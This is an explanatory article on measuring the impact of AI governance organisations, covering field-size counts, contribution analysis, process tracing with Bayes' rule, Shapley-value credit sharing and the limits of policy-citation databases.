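# How to measure the work of AI governance organisations

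## What do AI governance organisations do, and what could be measured?

AI governance covers the laws, norms, company policies and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. AI governance organisations try to change those rules or how people apply them. Most are non-profits, including think tanks, university centres, campaign groups and training programmes. Foundations and private donors fund much of the work, and they want to know whether their money changes anything. This is hard to measure because an institute that publishes papers on regulation has no equivalent of a company's sales figures, and any effects it has come through other people's decisions, often years later.

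### Seven kinds of work

The work falls roughly into seven kinds.

| Kind | What people do | An organisation | A typical product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy research | Study a question of regulation or strategy and recommend an answer | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | A report on the supply chain for advanced chips |
| Advocacy | Press lawmakers, officials or the public for a decision | Future of Life Institute | The March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models |
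| Standards | Write technical rules that companies can follow to show that a product is safe or lawful | AI Standards Lab | Draft text for a standards committee |
| Convening | Bring together people who would otherwise not talk | Safe AI Forum | A joint statement by Chinese and Western scientists |
| Talent programmes | Train people and place them in policy jobs | Horizon Institute for Public Service | A fellowship in a US agency or congressional office |
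| Watchdogs | Check what AI companies do against a benchmark | SaferAI | A rating of companies' risk management |
| Forecasting | Estimate what AI will be able to do, and when | AI Futures Project | A dated scenario of rapid AI progress |

Many organisations do several of these at once. The Future of Life Institute both campaigns and grades AI companies on safety. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, Luke Muehlhauser, who oversaw the grants at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), listed the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) both as a research group and as a way of bringing capable people into the field. This mixing makes even the cost of the work uncertain. Muehlhauser sorted past grants by the share that went to AI governance rather than to the grantee's other projects, using three wide bands (under 35%, 35% to 90%, over 90%), and he called the results guesses.

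### How large is the field?

The field is small. In September 2025 an analyst counted 45 organisations doing non-technical AI safety work, meaning policy, governance and advocacy, and estimated that they had 489 full-time-equivalent staff (two half-time people count as one). He had estimated about 100 people in 2022. For the newer list, he searched the web, partly with an AI research tool, then visited each organisation's site and guessed how many of its staff worked on AI safety.

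The total depends heavily on what counts as an organisation. It includes 85 people at three government bodies in Brussels, London and Washington, 20 at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and 15 at Open Philanthropy, which mostly makes grants. Without those six entries, 39 organisations and about 370 people remain. A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which has 25 people on the list, thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned the most advanced AI. Other readers objected that the list leaves out people, many of them academics, who do relevant work but don't call it AI governance. More than 300 researchers now use the tag "AI governance" on Google Scholar, up from 45 in 2022.

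In May 2025, an American advocate separately counted the US part of the field to compare how many people study AI policy with how many argue for it in front of decision-makers. He read the staff pages of the organisations he knew, checked LinkedIn, and sorted people by job title. He counted a "researcher", "fellow" or "policy analyst" as a researcher, and a "government relations associate" or "communications director" as an advocate. He divided managers and support staff according to what their organisation mostly did. He counted 202.5 researchers and 55.75 advocates, or about 3.6 to one.

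That ratio depends on whom he chose to count. He left out government employees, most professors, technical researchers and everyone at organisations devoted to recruiting. He also left out the forecasting group Epoch AI, whose 22 staff would raise the ratio to 4.0 if they counted as researchers, and his own ten-person group, which would lower it to 3.1 if all ten counted as advocates. The figure also omits the 56 advocates' opponents, who oppose any coordinated regulation of AI. He did not publish the names, so nobody can repeat the count exactly. He also had a stake in the answer, because he was arguing that money should move from research to advocacy, after most of the field's institutional funders had turned his group down.

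Job titles also don't fully show what people do, since many researchers brief officials. He adjusted for this by assuming that every researcher spends a tenth of the week on advocacy and does it half as well per hour as a specialist. The ratio of research to advocacy is then roughly 180 to 65, still close to three to one. None of these adjustments brings the two totals close to equal, so the broad finding looks sound for the groups he chose to count.

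The balance matters for measurement because some kinds of work are further from their goal than others. The same advocate ranked activities by how many steps they are from changing AI companies' incentives. Passing or enforcing a law is zero steps away, persuading a legislator is one, drafting a bill is two, commenting on someone else's proposal is three, and general writing about AI risk is at least four. He concludes that many researchers should become advocates, but evaluators face a difficulty whether or not he is right. A paper four steps away has no effect until other people do four more things, and the author sees the same result whichever one fails.

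### Following one paper from activity to impact

Evaluators have a term for each of these steps. An activity is what staff spend their time on. An output is what they directly produce, such as a report, a meeting or a training place. An outcome is a change in what other people know, decide or do. Impact is the final effect on the world, which for most of these organisations means fewer or less severe harms from AI. A theory of change is the stated chain of steps from activities to goal, and an indicator is any observable sign that one of the steps has happened.

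Muehlhauser opened his account with a policy paper whose effects can be traced almost to the end of such a chain, though it concerns nuclear weapons. In 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. Ash Carter and several colleagues wrote a report, *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, for a task force on proliferation funded by the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations. Shortly before publication, the president of the Carnegie foundation arranged for them to present their findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Carter stayed after the meeting to draft a bill with three Senate staff members. By Nunn's account, senators reached a consensus within three to four weeks. The resulting Nunn-Lugar Act paid for the former Soviet states to decommission weapons, and by 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles.

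Most of these links are documented. The report exists, participants wrote about the meeting, the text of the law is public, and officials counted the warheads. The evidence that the report changed the senators' minds is weaker, because it is Nunn's own statement, four years later, that the report had an "astounding effect". Carter recalled that the two senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme, which leaves open how much credit the report deserves (a section below covers this problem). The last link, whether the Act kept warheads from terrorists and hostile states, can't be documented in the same way, because nobody can count the thefts that would have taken place without it.

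Also, a funder picked this case because it went well. Reports that no senator read leave nothing to trace, so the example doesn't show how often a policy paper gets this far.

For an ordinary paper, the record most often lacks a link between publication and an official's decision. In *Troubling translation*, Meyer (2025) examined two bodies that bring researchers together with policymakers, one of them the consortium around the US AI Safety Institute. She concluded that research reaches policy through relationships, and that simplifying the findings is not enough. If so, download figures are a weak sign of influence. The American advocate suggested that researchers ask themselves blunter questions: which officials have I spoken to this month, did any change their mind, and did any promise to do something as a result? The answers describe outcomes, and an organisation can record them at the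 time, when memories are fresher than Nunn's was.

### Adopting a rule and getting an effect

Accounts of success usually end once the official is persuaded and the government adopts the rule. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, called the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, "highly effective". They pointed out that it had found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, that non-profits elsewhere had taken up its testing tools, that it had drawn technical specialists into government on lower pay, and that ten other countries had set up similar bodies. The vulnerabilities are an output and the rest are outcomes. An evaluator should record these respectable achievements, but they don't show whether anyone has come to less harm.

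Even after governments adopt a rule, they often fail to carry it out. The Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation, compares AI policy in 135 countries through a network of regional experts. Its press release *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, carried by the business news site Zawya, summarises its second survey, with data from November 2023 to September 2025. The experts found evidence of implementation for only 55% of active government frameworks for responsible AI, and for 45% of those in the Global South. The true rates may be higher, since the experts could have missed some implementation. Still, counting every adopted framework as a success would include many that governments have barely implemented.

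Asking the people who implement a policy helps with this step, because they know whether staff and powers followed the announcement. *Algorithmic Accountability for the Public Sector* (2021), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership, examines early rules on governments' use of algorithms from the perspective of those who had to implement them. These people are less well placed to judge whether citizens now get fairer decisions.

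In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, described the same gap in a report on productivity claims about AI in public services. According to a summary of the report in *Measuring up* (Parker, 2026), studies measure the time or money that an AI tool saves but leave unclear what this does for the service. Social workers told the institute's researchers that transcription tools could free time for the people they look after, but some managers implied that they might use the time to raise caseloads instead. That could leave staff more stressed and the service no better, even though the tools would save the same number of minutes. The institute also warned that a single estimate of this kind can influence decisions to spend billions (Markson, 2026, *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*). A funder who relies on a count of adopted policies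 runs a similar risk, because the count is easy to get but shows little about the people the policies are meant to protect.

### Why the last link is so hard to measure

Malaria programmes are easier to measure than AI governance work. Health workers test people with fever for the parasite and record the result. Researchers have given bed nets to some villages before others and compared how many children died in each. There are more than 200 million malaria cases a year, so the effect of a successful programme soon shows up in the figures. Nobody disputes that fewer cases would be an improvement.

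It is hard to measure whether an organisation is helping to prevent an AI catastrophe, because an averted catastrophe leaves nothing to count and there is only one world to observe, with no comparison group. Even an enormous achievement would be hard to detect. Suppose, for illustration, that a set of policies cuts the yearly chance of disaster from 2% to 1%. The probability of ten years without a disaster would then be about 90% with the policies and about 82% without them. Someone who began with even odds on whether the policies worked would, after ten years without a disaster, have moved only to about 53%.

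Lesser harms from AI do occur, and people can count them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri mention AI agents hacking governments, for example. But the number of recorded incidents rises with the number of systems in use and the effort put into reporting, so a good reporting law would probably increase it.

Measurement is also difficult because people disagree about which outcomes are good. Muehlhauser called this "sign uncertainty", meaning doubt about whether reaching a goal would do good or harm. It adds to the usual doubt about whether anyone can reach the goal. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or increase it by giving an advantage to states with lower safety standards. Faster AI development might bring growth and calmer politics, or leave too little time to prepare.

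Open Philanthropy worked through how a risk of harm changes the value of a grant. A $1 million grant with a 40% chance of 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of no effect has an expected value of 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 per unit. If the grant instead has a 40% chance of the same benefit, a 40% chance of no effect and a 20% chance of 100 units of harm, its expected value is 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20 units, or $50,000 per unit. The second grant is worth half as much, although its chance of success is the same. If 100 units of benefit and 100 units of harm were equally likely, the expected value would be zero. An indicator such as "the bill passed" does not capture these differences.

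People disagree about how deep the uncertainty goes. Muehlhauser wrote in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021) that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing goals with experienced people in the field and found very little consensus on which were worth pursuing, or even on whether faster AI progress raised or lowered the risk. Four years later, the American advocate argued that companies were building dangerous systems under almost no binding rules, so nearly any AI governance policy would be a major improvement. On that view, a passed bill is good evidence of success, whereas on Muehlhauser's 2021 view it shows that something has changed, but whether for the better is still open to argument.

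One response is to fund work that would be useful whichever goals turn out to be right. Open Philanthropy put much of its money into research on which goals to pursue, and into people and institutions. These are easy to count, but the number of trained analysts doesn't show whether the world is safer. Another response is to study whether a policy helps or harms, where the evidence allows. For example, after a strict law passes, researchers can check whether AI developers moved their work to countries with looser rules. No comparable check exists yet for whether slower AI progress makes disaster less likely.

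## How can anyone tell whether an organisation caused a policy change?

Senators Nunn and Lugar already had a scheme of their own in hand, so Ash Carter's report on Soviet warheads may have been only one of several causes of the Nunn-Lugar Act. Evaluators call this kind of claim contribution, and use attribution for the claim that the report caused the Act wholly or in some stated share. Carter's own account supports contribution much better than attribution.

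Most professional advocacy evaluators look for evidence that an organisation contributed to a policy change, rather than that it caused the change alone. Devlin-Foltz and Fagen (2012), in *Advocacy Evaluation*, argued that evaluators can rarely trace a policy change to a single actor, and that trying to do so may cause harm. If only one member of a coalition can have the credit, every member will claim it and they will start to fall out. The paper's example is the Strategic Alliance, 14 Californian groups that promote healthy eating and exercise. Its members often campaign alone, but in 2005 they proposed a ten-point plan against childhood obesity under the alliance's name. No member can attribute the results of a joint campaign to itself, but the alliance has more credibility than any one member, so a win is more likely and all of them can claim to have contributed.

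This is good advice for keeping a coalition together, but "contributed" tells funders little, because almost every group that signed a letter contributed in some sense. In *Making causal claims*, John Mayne, an evaluation specialist whose method appears below, offered a stricter meaning. He argued that a programme makes a difference if it is a necessary part of a package of causes that together were sufficient for the result. Suppose a bill passes because of a persistent committee chair, a scandal in the news and a think tank's draft text. If the bill would have failed without a usable text, the draft was a contributory cause, even though it could not have got the bill passed alone. A group whose letter was not a necessary part of any such package did not contribute in this sense.

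### Why a controlled trial rarely fits

There is only one US Congress, and it either passes a given bill or doesn't, so researchers have no comparison group like those in trials of bed nets. Advocates could run smaller trials, for example by briefing a random selection of legislators on AI incidents and comparing what they and the others later say in committee. But legislators talk to each other, so the comparison group would soon hear the argument too, and no sensible advocate would leave briefing the committee chair to chance. Even a trial without these problems would measure only the effect on what legislators say, and the funder wants to know the effect on the law. Comparing US states has a different weakness, because campaigners tend to go first to the states where they expect to win.

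A trial also needs a treatment that stays the same, but advocates change their plans. Devlin-Foltz and Fagen mentioned an evaluation of advocacy for family planning in Tanzania. When the national government's budget and policies shifted, the advocates turned to district governments, and the evaluators changed their indicators to match. Holding the advocates to their original plan would have made the campaign easier to study but less effective.

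Secrecy is probably the hardest problem. In *Refining advocacy assessment*, Buffardi, Hearn and Tilley (2017) reviewed about five years of evaluating advocacy for the Overseas Development Institute, a British think tank. Most of the activities they had seen were some form of conversation, often between two people in private with nobody taking notes. Either person may have reason to exaggerate the influence or play it down, so the evaluator doesn't know in which direction an account is biased. The three evaluators also kept meeting the same few people, who had spent their careers on one issue and moved between governments, campaign groups and funders. An official who received advice may be a former colleague of the person who gave it, so there are few independent witnesses. A field as small as AI governance is likely to have the same problem.

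### Contribution analysis, step by step

*Contribution analysis* (Mayne, 2008) proposed a method for cases where an experiment isn't practical. The evaluator writes down how the programme is supposed to have produced the result, then tests that account and the main alternatives against the evidence. Robin Kane, Carlisle Levine and two other evaluators adapted the method to advocacy, and *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work* (Kane, Levine and colleagues, 2017) applied it to five cases in US state and national policy.

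One of the cases they have used to teach it is about the Modernizing Foreign Assistance Network (MFAN), a coalition that campaigns for reform of American foreign aid. In 2010 President Obama signed the first presidential directive on global development, which MFAN had pushed for. The Hewlett Foundation later commissioned an evaluation of the coalition's work from 2008 to 2016.

In Mayne's first step, the evaluator and the people who want the answer agree on a specific question of cause and effect. Kane and Levine (2018), in *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work*, listed three for the directive, asking to what extent, and how, MFAN contributed to its being issued, to its content, and to the changes that followed from it. They were wise to separate these questions, because a coalition might have no effect on whether a president signs a directive but a large effect on what it says, or might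 secure good wording that agencies then ignore.

The second step is to set out the theory of change, the assumptions it depends on, and rival explanations for the result. In the MFAN case, one obvious rival is that a new administration wanted a directive on development anyway. Levine gave a general list of rivals in an online reply to a reader's question: advocacy by other organisations, outside events that created an opening, and policymakers acting on their own initiative.

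Third, the evaluator collects the evidence that already exists, starting with the people closest to the campaign. Kane, Levine and colleagues, in *Using Contribution Analysis to Explore Potential Causal Linkages*, recommended building a timeline of meetings, press work and briefing papers, and comparing it with the dates when the policy changed. This can settle some questions with little effort. For example, if the wording of a clause was fixed in March, a paper published in May did not produce it.

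The evaluator then drafts the "contribution story", a short account of what the advocates did and how much it seems to have mattered, noting where the evidence is thin and which rival explanations have not been ruled out. Mayne's fifth step is to look for the missing evidence, ideally from policymakers. Levine's *Using Contribution Analysis to Explore Causal Relationships in Advocacy and Policy Change* advises interviewers to ask first how the change came about, and to name the organisation only after hearing the answer. An official who mentions MFAN unprompted gives better evidence than one who agrees, when asked, that MFAN was helpful. Evaluators also have to consider whether the interview could do damage, since an official may dislike being asked who gave her the idea. The sixth step is to revise the story and present the evidence for and against it. Kane and colleagues added a seventh,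 in which the advocates use the finished story to plan their next campaign.

The Hewlett evaluators applied the method to four policy outcomes. One, a rewrite of the Foreign Assistance Act of 1961, never became law, so they did not study only successes. *MFAN Evaluation Finds Focused, Effective Coalition Shaping Foreign Assistance Policy* (Ingran, San Martin and Veillette, 2017) reported the results for the coalition. The evaluators concluded that members had achieved more together than they would have separately, that MFAN's focus on making aid effective had united a divided aid community, and that its work with Congress had built bipartisan support and put reform-friendly language into many bills. They also found missed opportunities, particularly over the congressional directives that tie aid money to particular uses.

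Some of these conclusions are easier to check than others. A sceptic can read the bills and look for the language. The claim that members did better together than apart is harder to check, because it depends on what would have happened without the coalition. The evidence for it came from surveys and interviews, in which members had good reason to speak well of a network they had chosen to join. The evaluators also worked closely with the coalition, according to *William and Flora Hewlett Foundation*, a project page by RK Evaluation & Strategies, one of the evaluators' firms. The method calls for this closeness, because only advocates can say what they thought they were doing, but it makes looking for rival explanations more important.

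Even a small programme can have too many possible causal explanations for that search to cover them all. A reader of the online article by Kane and colleagues pointed out that a programme with six outputs and six outcomes has 36 possible causal links, which can combine in 2^36 ways, or about 69 billion. He suggested that evaluators get help from search algorithms. Levine replied that her team treats a campaign's briefs, meetings and events as one package and asks whether the package mattered. That answers the objection for a funder who wants to know whether a campaign worked, but not for one deciding whether to pay for more briefs or more meetings. Buffardi and colleagues found that evaluators often cannot separate the effects of such activities, because organisations tend to do everything in their repertoire at once.

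### What happened when Itad tried it

*Tools and Tips for Implementing Contribution Analysis* (Hopkins, 2021) draws lessons from five projects, each lasting six to 18 months with a team of fewer than ten. Laura Hopkins, who leads work on advocacy evaluation at the consultancy Itad, reports that her team never managed to carry out contribution analysis's six steps in order. When she asked an audience at the UK Evaluation Society's 2019 conference whether anyone had, nobody raised a hand.

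Evaluators sometimes cannot interview the people who could verify their findings. In Germany, her team wanted a member of parliament to verify its findings about a policy change, but the interview never happened because parties were negotiating a coalition throughout data collection, so the team softened its claims. In a similar case, Kane and colleagues could not reach the policymaker and other sources disagreed, so they published their analysis and said that they could reach no firm conclusion. Both teams were right to limit their claims, and a funder should trust an evaluator more for having done so at least once.

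Another difficulty is that funders often ask "what is the influence of our work?", which is too broad to answer in a year. Hopkins recommends starting from a specific outcome and working backwards. In her example, Country A increased its funding for an issue because Country B, a political rival, had already done so. Country B had acted because it was about to host a political event on the issue and a foundation had paid for a timely report. After tracing these causes, the evaluator asks what the funder's grantees did, and finds that one had published articles in favour of Country B as host and three others had helped to spread the report. An evaluator who begins with the grantees' articles is likely to find a way to link them to Country A's funding increase, and may never learn about the rivalry.

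The budget usually runs out at the fifth step. Hopkins wrote that there is rarely enough money to look closely at more than a handful of alternative explanations, and that by then everyone is tired and drawn to the first draft. She suggests that team members take turns as "bias detector". She also recommends showing early findings to the client and following only the leads that interest them. This saves money, but a client that funded the work may be least interested in the lead that makes its grant look unnecessary. Evaluators who follow this advice should probably reserve part of the budget for rival explanations, whatever the client thinks of them.

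Contribution analysis also has a limit that a larger budget wouldn't remove. Hopkins says it doesn't suit questions about return on investment or attribution. It produces a credible story, so two funders could each receive one and still not know which had spent its money better.

### Process tracing and Bayes' rule

A credible story may still be false, so one safeguard is to ask how well each piece of evidence distinguishes it from rival explanations. BetterEvaluation's *Evaluating policy influence and advocacy* summarises a well-known attempt, Michael Quinn Patton's study of a campaign to influence a US Supreme Court decision. Several foundations had put more than $2 million into the nine-month campaign. Patton interviewed people, read the arguments, the decision, the news coverage and the campaign's own documents, and tried to eliminate rival explanations until the most valid one remained.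 He judged that the campaign had contributed significantly to the decision. His approach depends on having a full list of rival explanations, but the justices, who knew the most, deliberate in secret.

Political scientists use a more formal version of this method, called process tracing. The researcher follows the steps by which one thing is supposed to have led to another, and at each step asks what evidence should exist if the account is true and what should exist if it is false. *Monitoring and evaluation of policy influence and advocacy* (Tsui, Hearn and Young, 2014) includes process tracing among its methods for understanding causes, with four standard tests. A true account would almost certainly pass a "hoop" test, so failing it is strong evidence against the account, but passing it proves little. Few false accounts would pass a "smoking gun" test, so passing it is strong evidence for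 the account, but failing it proves little. A "straw in the wind" test makes the account slightly more or less likely, and a "doubly decisive" test settles whether it is true.

Bayes' rule puts numbers on this. Write H for the claim that a group contributed and E for a piece of evidence. Then

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H)].

Suppose a legislature passes an AI bill with a clause requiring companies to report serious incidents, and a think tank says it contributed to the clause. Before looking at any evidence, the evaluator puts the probability that it did at 0.3. She then discovers that the committee's first draft contains an odd phrase from a memo the think tank had sent a month earlier. She thinks the chance of finding this is 0.6 if the think tank contributed and 0.1 if it didn't. The second chance isn't zero because the committee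 and the think tank might both have borrowed the phrase from somewhere else. The probability that the think tank contributed rises to (0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72.

Now suppose she had instead learned only that the think tank met the committee's staff. The chance of a meeting is, say, 0.9 if the think tank contributed. It is 0.7 even if the think tank didn't, because active groups meet staff on most bills, including those they have no effect on. Learning of the meeting therefore raises the probability that the think tank contributed from 0.3 to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.49), or about 0.36. The meeting is weak evidence because it was likely either way.

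| What the evaluator finds | Chance if the group contributed | Chance if it did not | Probability of contribution (from 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The draft repeats an odd phrase from the group's memo | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.72 |
| The group met the committee's staff | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.36 |
| The group never met the committee's staff | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.13 |
| The lead official denies any influence | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.27 |

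The last row of the table applies to a real case. Levine evaluated a campaign that included a children's march, and the policymaker whom the marchers wanted to influence told her that he knew nothing about it. She concluded that it wasn't in his interest to admit that children had swayed him. She may well have been right, but an evaluator who counts every admission in a group's favour and explains away every denial can never find that a group failed. With the table's illustrative numbers, a denial is weak evidence against the group, because officials usually deny influence whether or not there was any. An admission would be strong evidence for the group. Its probability is 0.2 if the group had influence and 0.05 if it didn't, so an admission would raise the probability of influence from 0.3 to about 0.63.

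The evaluator makes up all these numbers, and the starting figure matters a great deal. With a prior of 0.1, the odd phrase raises her estimate only to 0.4, but with a prior of 0.5 it raises it to 0.86. Process tracing still relies on her judgement, but it requires her to state it, so that a critic can say which number is wrong. Many evaluators ask only how well the evidence fits the group's story, and the formula also requires them to estimate how likely that evidence would be if the story were false.

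Evaluators are also likely to make errors when they combine several pieces of evidence. If the evaluator found a second, independent clue as strong as the odd phrase, the probability would rise from 0.72 to 0.94. But if two officials told her that the think tank was behind the clause, and both had heard it from the think tank's director, their accounts would amount to one clue, and counting them as two would make her far too confident. In a small field where people repeat each other's stories, this may be the most common error.

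### Interviews, ratings and debriefs

Much of the evidence for such tests comes from people, and ordinary interviews have the faults already described. *Unique Methods in Advocacy Evaluation* (Coffman and Reed, 2010) describes several techniques designed for advocacy, three of which collect people's judgements more systematically.

For bellwether interviews, the evaluator chooses influential people in the public and private sectors whose views tend to predict where policy is going. An evaluator explained on AEA365, the American Evaluation Association's blog, that interviewees don't learn the specific topic in advance, only that the conversation will cover a range of policy issues. The evaluator records whether they raise the issue without a prompt, what they know about it and how likely they think action is. Suppose three of thirty bellwethers mentioned AI incident reporting last year and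 twelve do so now. The issue has clearly moved up the agenda, but a widely reported accident could have caused this as easily as a think tank's work, so the result is weak evidence of who was responsible. The choice of interviewees can also distort the result. Levine noted that policymakers are more willing to talk to an evaluator they know, and an evaluator who knows many AI policy people may end up with a sample that follows the issue more closely than most.

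In policymaker ratings, advocates or others close to the issue score each legislator's support for a policy, and usually the legislator's influence over it and their own confidence in the scores. They repeat the ratings later to see what has changed. The ratings are biased because the raters want to believe that their meetings worked. The raters also know most about the legislators who agree to see them.

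Scoring what legislators do, rather than what advocates think of them, reduces this problem. Devlin-Foltz and Fagen printed a sample scorecard that gives a member of Congress one point for attending an event on the issue, two for signing a letter to policymakers, four for pressing for more funding and five for holding a conference with policymakers. Anyone can check most of these actions. But if the evaluator adds up the points, a member who attends one event, expresses interest in another, posts a friendly comment online and does some related volunteering gets four, the same as one who pressed for more funding. The sample also has no line for sponsoring or voting for a bill, which is what the advocates ultimately want. A rising score also doesn't show why the member changed, because their constituents may have changed their views first.

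The evaluation firm Innovation Network developed the intense-period debrief while following the Coalition for Comprehensive Immigration Reform's campaign in 2006. In an account published by the Global Family Research Project, the firm says its staff faced so many email lists, documents and field reports that the usual methods stopped working. They instead began to question advocates as a group soon after each burst of activity. The evaluators ask what happened, how the campaign responded, what seemed to work and what people would do differently.

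Debriefs are useful mainly because they are held early. Nunn praised Carter's report with hindsight, whereas advocates at a debrief often don't yet know the outcome. But only advocates attend, and each has a reason to impress colleagues. A careful evaluator would treat the notes as a record of what advocates believed at the time, and would check the important claims with someone they were trying to persuade.

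### Dividing the credit

Even when the evidence is good and everyone agrees which groups contributed to a policy change, a funder comparing grants will still want to know how much credit each group deserves. The usual way of working this out goes wrong when several groups contributed.

The usual method is to ask what would have happened without the organisation (the counterfactual). Suppose group A drafted a law, group B won over the governing party and group C won over the opposition, and the law would have failed if any one of them had been absent. Each group's funder can correctly count one law, but adding their counts gives three laws when the legislature passed only one.

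The counterfactual question can also give too little credit. If B and C could each have won the vote without the other, removing either one alone changes nothing, so each gets zero credit even though winning the vote took at least one of them. By Mayne's definition both were contributory causes, since each was a necessary part of a package that would have been enough to win the vote.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, avoids both faults. Imagine the groups joining the campaign one at a time. Whoever turns a failing campaign into a successful one gets the credit for that order of joining. Then average over every possible order. With n groups, and with v(S) standing for what a set of groups S would achieve alone, group i receives

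φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't include i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

If A, B and C are all necessary, the law passes only when the last one joins. They can join in six orders, and each group comes last in two of them, so each gets 2/6, or one third, of the credit, and the shares add up to one law.

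Now suppose that the law needs A together with either B or C.

| Order of joining | Group that completes the law |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A completes the law in four of the six orders, so it gets 2/3 of the credit. B and C get 1/6 each. This seems about right, since nobody could replace A, while B and C could replace each other. Under a plain counterfactual, A would get all the credit and B and C would get none.

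The choice between counterfactual value and Shapley value affects how funders spend money. Suppose a law is worth $9 million to the public and depends on three groups, each of which needs a $4 million grant. If each funder reasons that its $4 million buys a $9 million law, all three pay, and together they spend $12 million on something worth $9 million. If each counts only its Shapley value, which is a third of the law or $3 million, none of them pays, which is the right result. But the Shapley value can mislead if the first two funders have already spent their money and can't get it back. The third must then choose between paying $4 million for a $9 million law and having no law, so it should pay, even though its Shapley value is only $3 million. The Shapley value is a fair way to divide credit afterwards and to stop several funders from paying too much together, but the counterfactual is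 the better guide for a funder who knows what the others have already done.

Funders seldom have the information for either calculation, and the Shapley value needs far more of it. The evaluator has to judge what every possible combination of groups would have achieved, including the combination with no groups in it. Three groups make eight combinations, and ten make 1,024. Only one of these actually occurred. Each of the others is a counterfactual of the kind that took Hopkins's teams months to investigate, and the answers would be probabilities. Funders also often don't know which groups other than their own grantees were involved.

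The evaluator chooses which participants to include. If the evaluator decides that the committee chair was a fourth necessary party, each group's share falls from a third to a quarter, though nothing about the campaign has changed. If C had split into two organisations before the campaign, and both had been necessary, together they would have received half the credit instead of a third. Paying groups by their Shapley value would therefore give them a reason to split up.

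For these reasons, exact shares of credit make more sense in invented cases than in real ones (a later section covers disputes over credit for AI laws). A funder can still use the idea roughly by asking each grantee after a win who else was essential and who else could have done the grantee's part. A group that can name no one for either question has probably overstated its role. If three grantees each say that the law would have failed without them, the funder should count one law and divide the credit for it.

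## What do citations say about policy research?

Finding out whether a group helped to cause one law can take an evaluator months, so organisations usually count things such as papers, downloads and mentions in official documents instead. For *Whose Bright Idea Was That?* (2023), Bressan and Hoxtell asked think-tank staff around the world how they measured their effect. None claimed to have a system that was useful across the board, and most doubted the value of at least some of the figures their organisations collected. One reason is that few funders will pay for evaluation. Another is that funders often require a simple chain from activity to result, which leaves out what everyone else was doing.

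The table lists the usual indicators, starting with those furthest from a decision.

| Indicator | What it can show | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | Staff finished the work | Perhaps no official needed it |
| Downloads | Somebody opened the file | The reader may be a student or a rival |
| Academic citations | Other researchers used or disputed the paper | Few papers that interest academics reach officials |
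| Policy citations | The writer of a policy document knew of the paper | Officials borrow without citing, and cite in support of decisions they have already made |
| Requests for advice | An official expects a useful answer | Officials often ask people who already agree with them |
| Adopted recommendations | A decision matches the advice | The decision might have been the same without it |

Publication counts can overstate or understate an organisation's influence. *What is Think Tank impact?*, by Todd Moss, describes how several organisations worked for years to get the World Bank to drop its ban on nuclear projects, and succeeded without publishing a report or holding a public event. Their campaign would have scored zero on a count of outputs. Moss, who founded the Energy for Growth Hub, a think tank that works on electricity supply in poorer countries, thinks that one phone call to the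 right person may be worth more than 100 meetings.

The Hewlett Foundation, which funds think tanks, has described a meeting at which South Asian researchers talked confidently about the problems they wanted to solve, such as worker safety in Bangladesh. When a session on "measuring impact" began, they talked instead about numbers of papers, events and tweets. The foundation distinguishes instrumental use of research, where findings shape a specific policy, from conceptual use, where they change how officials think about a problem. Much AI governance research probably aims at conceptual use first, and counts seldom capture it because officials who absorb an idea have little reason to say where it came from.

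### How a policy-citation database works

Of the measures in the table, policy citations come closest to an objective count. The main source is Overton, a commercial database launched in 2019. Its software collects public documents from the websites of selected governments, parliaments, international bodies and think tanks. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 17.5 million documents from 2,534 sources in a June 2025 copy of the database.

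The software then splits each document into paragraphs and scores each paragraph for signs of a reference, such as an author's name, a journal title or "et al." If the score is high enough, it picks out the title, year and source and searches for them in Overton's collection of policy documents and in Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications with permanent identifiers (DOIs). It accepts a result if the wording is similar enough to the original paragraph.

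Overton sets its matching thresholds so that its software misses a real reference more often than it records a false one. Its *How are scholarly references matched in policy documents?* gives the targets: at least 98% of matches should be correct, and the software should find at least 80% of references to scholarly work. The company reports finding 95% or more in most English-language sources that cite journal articles. If these figures are right, the count is good enough for a university with thousands of references, but a small AI policy group may have only five, and at 80% the software would miss one of them.

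Journal articles are also the easiest to track, and many AI governance papers never appear in a journal. Overton says its software can't match a scholarly paper that is missing from Crossref, unless Overton has separately indexed it as a policy document. The preprint server that AI researchers use most registers its DOIs with a different agency, so officials could cite a preprint often and Overton might record none of those citations. Even for indexed work, one search doesn't find everything. Staff at the United Nations University ended up using five kinds of query to look up their own research, according to UNU's *Tracking research policy impact*.

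### What the count leaves out

Citation data miss private policy documents and workshop reports, informal advice on what not to do, and unrecorded conversations, as Overton's founder Euan Adie noted in *Policy impact has too many stories and not enough data* (2020). Overton's *Using policy related metrics responsibly in research assessment* adds older documents and the many books without DOIs. Missing internal briefings is a serious problem for AI governance, because officials probably get much of their advice on such a fast-moving subject from them. Bills are public but seldom cite research, so a think tank that drafted a clause gets no citation for its most direct success (a later section deals with edits to bills).

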